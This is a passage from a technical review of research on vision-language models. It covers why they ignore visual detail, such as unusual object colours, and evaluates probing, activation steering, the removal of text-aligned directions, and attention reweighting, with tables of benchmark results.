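Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, argue that models usually encode the relevant detail but fail to use it. They tested ten models on 493 pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. A probe could recover the colour with an AUROC above 0.86 a tenth of the way through each network. The probe's confidence was almost the same whether the model favoured the visible colour or the usual one. The activations for the altered and normal pictures also differed by similar amounts in both cases, with ratios from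 0.81 to 1.20 across the models.

This is fairly good evidence that the colour was available, but the way the researchers identified failures weakens the comparison. They used the logit lens to see which colour word scored higher at the last layer. By that measure, InternVL2 favoured the visible colour in only 57% of the pictures, yet in a later test on 293 of them, 83.6% of its answers followed the image. The model's "failures" therefore probably include many pictures that it answered correctly.

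The team also reports that the gap between the two scores at the last layer predicts how often a model succeeds. This is true almost by definition, because a model succeeds when the visible colour scores higher.

In a causal test, the researchers replaced all the activations at one layer with those from a picture of the object in its usual colour. This changed 60% to 84% of outputs from the visible colour to the usual one. Replacing only the text tokens' activations had almost no effect, so the image tokens carried the colour. However, when the inserted activations come from a picture of a yellow banana, yellow is the correct answer for that picture. The result confirms that the model uses the image, but it doesn't show a prior overriding a colour that the model has encoded.

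*Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) examined models' attention to photographs on which people had marked the evidence for the answer. Deep layers attended more to the marked regions than to the rest of the picture, whether or not the model answered correctly. Attending to the wrong place therefore cannot explain every wrong answer, but the finding does not show whether the model extracted the right information from the marked regions.

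### Steering towards the visible colour

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also tried to make the models rely more on the picture. They averaged the difference between activations for altered and normal pictures over 200 examples, then added that average to the activations at every token. A second version used an SAE to strengthen features linked to the altered pictures and weaken those linked to the normal ones. The table shows each method's accuracy in percent on the remaining 293 pictures, along with how many wrong answers it corrected and how many correct answers it made wrong.

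| Model | Unmodified | Average difference | Corrected / spoiled | SAE | Corrected / spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 86.0 | 87.4 | 6 / 2 | 88.1 | 6 / 0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 83.6 | 87.0 | 16 / 6 | 87.4 | 14 / 3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 88.4 | 91.8 | 11 / 1 | 90.4 | 8 / 2 |

The gains of 1.4 to 3.8 points carried over to new pictures of the same kind, but they may be slightly inflated because the researchers tried five layers per model and reported the best one, apparently using the same 293 pictures to choose it. The best layers came well before the point where the visible colour overtook the usual one. For InternVL2, steering at that point gained 0.3 points or less, so once again locating the conflict did not identify the best place to intervene.

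A more important gap is the lack of results for ordinary pictures. Adding the difference between blue and yellow bananas could push a model towards unusual answers in general, even for yellow bananas. Some methods for VQA-CP had the same fault.

Prompting is a simpler alternative to steering. In the altered-object tests by Vo and colleagues, prompts that urged care raised scores by about two to three points. The steering gains are of a similar size, but they come from different pictures and models, so the results don't establish which method is better.

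### Removing directions shared with text

*When Language Overwrites Vision* proposes that training makes visual tokens too similar to text, which masks visual detail. The researchers computed the principal components of caption embeddings, the directions in which those embeddings vary most, and removed the top few from each visual token. They used the same projection that removes a gender direction from CLIP, but measured each token relative to the average text embedding.

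After the removal, linear probes were better at identifying the objects in COCO pictures at every layer. Removing directions can't add information, and a linear probe can learn to ignore the directions that were removed. The improvement therefore shows that the remaining information is easier to learn from, but doesn't prove that the model couldn't access it before.

The effect on captions is better evidence. The table shows the percentage of captions that mention an absent object, then recall, which is the percentage of objects in the picture that the captions mention. VISTA and DMAS are other methods that steer activations.

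| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: absent object | Recall | LLaVA-1.5-7B: absent object | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 35.2 | 67.1 | 52.8 | 77.9 |
| Contrastive decoding | 33.1 | 61.0 | 51.6 | 77.4 |
| VISTA | 33.0 | 60.5 | 46.4 | 75.7 |
| DMAS | 31.2 | 65.3 | 48.8 | 77.6 |
| Removing text directions | 29.8 | 67.5 | 45.6 | 75.1 |

Removing text directions reduced errors in Qwen2.5-VL without lowering recall. In LLaVA, it lowered recall by 2.8 points, so some of the improvement may come from mentioning fewer objects. Both models scored slightly higher on two general benchmarks, MME and MMBench. The researchers used the same captioning benchmark to study how many components to remove and at which layer, which may have helped their method in the comparison.

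They also removed the text directions during fine-tuning, training only the connector between the image encoder and the language model. On captions for satellite and aerial images, Qwen2.5-VL scored 63.9 before training, 72.3 after ordinary fine-tuning and 74.7 after fine-tuning with the text directions removed. Across two models and two datasets, ordinary fine-tuning accounted for between half and 84% of the total gain, and removing the text directions added the rest. A developer with suitable captions could therefore get much of the benefit from ordinary fine-tuning alone.

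### Increasing attention to the image

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions, can also improve its use of images. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on four simulated tasks and tested it separately with questions about the pictures. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, they asked it how many holes the picture showed.

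Probes on the image encoder recovered the number of holes for about 66% to 69% of pictures throughout training. In the middle of the language model, probe accuracy rose from 81% to a peak of 93%. Before training, the model answered only 29% of these questions correctly, so it left much of the available information unused. Part of that gap, however, arose because only the probe had been trained on labelled examples.

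During training, the language model's attention shifted slightly from text to image tokens. To test whether this shift mattered, Zhang's team added a constant $\lambda$ to the attention scores of image tokens, before the softmax, in the second half of the untrained language model. This multiplies an image token's weight relative to a text token by $e^{\lambda}$, or about 1.6 if $\lambda$ is 0.5. Accuracy rose from 28.9% to 33.9% on FrozenLake and by 1.1 to 2.9 points on the other three tasks. When the team gave the extra weight to text tokens instead, accuracy fell on three tasks and did not change on the fourth.

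The published percentages are consistent with test sets of 180 pictures each for FrozenLake and the card game EzPoints, so the gains there amount to nine and two more correct answers, respectively. With Qwen3-VL, LLaVA and Gemma, the method also improved accuracy on all three tasks tested, by 0.6 to 11.1 percentage points. On FrozenLake, it raised Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy from 42.2% to 53.3%, slightly above the 51.9% the same model reached through reinforcement learning.

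Supervised fine-tuning did not improve the answers to these questions, but it had trained the model to imitate expert moves in the games, so fine-tuning on labelled pictures of the grids would be a fairer comparison. The attention change also can't teach a model to plan its moves. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate in the FrozenLake game itself from 15.6% to 78.1%.
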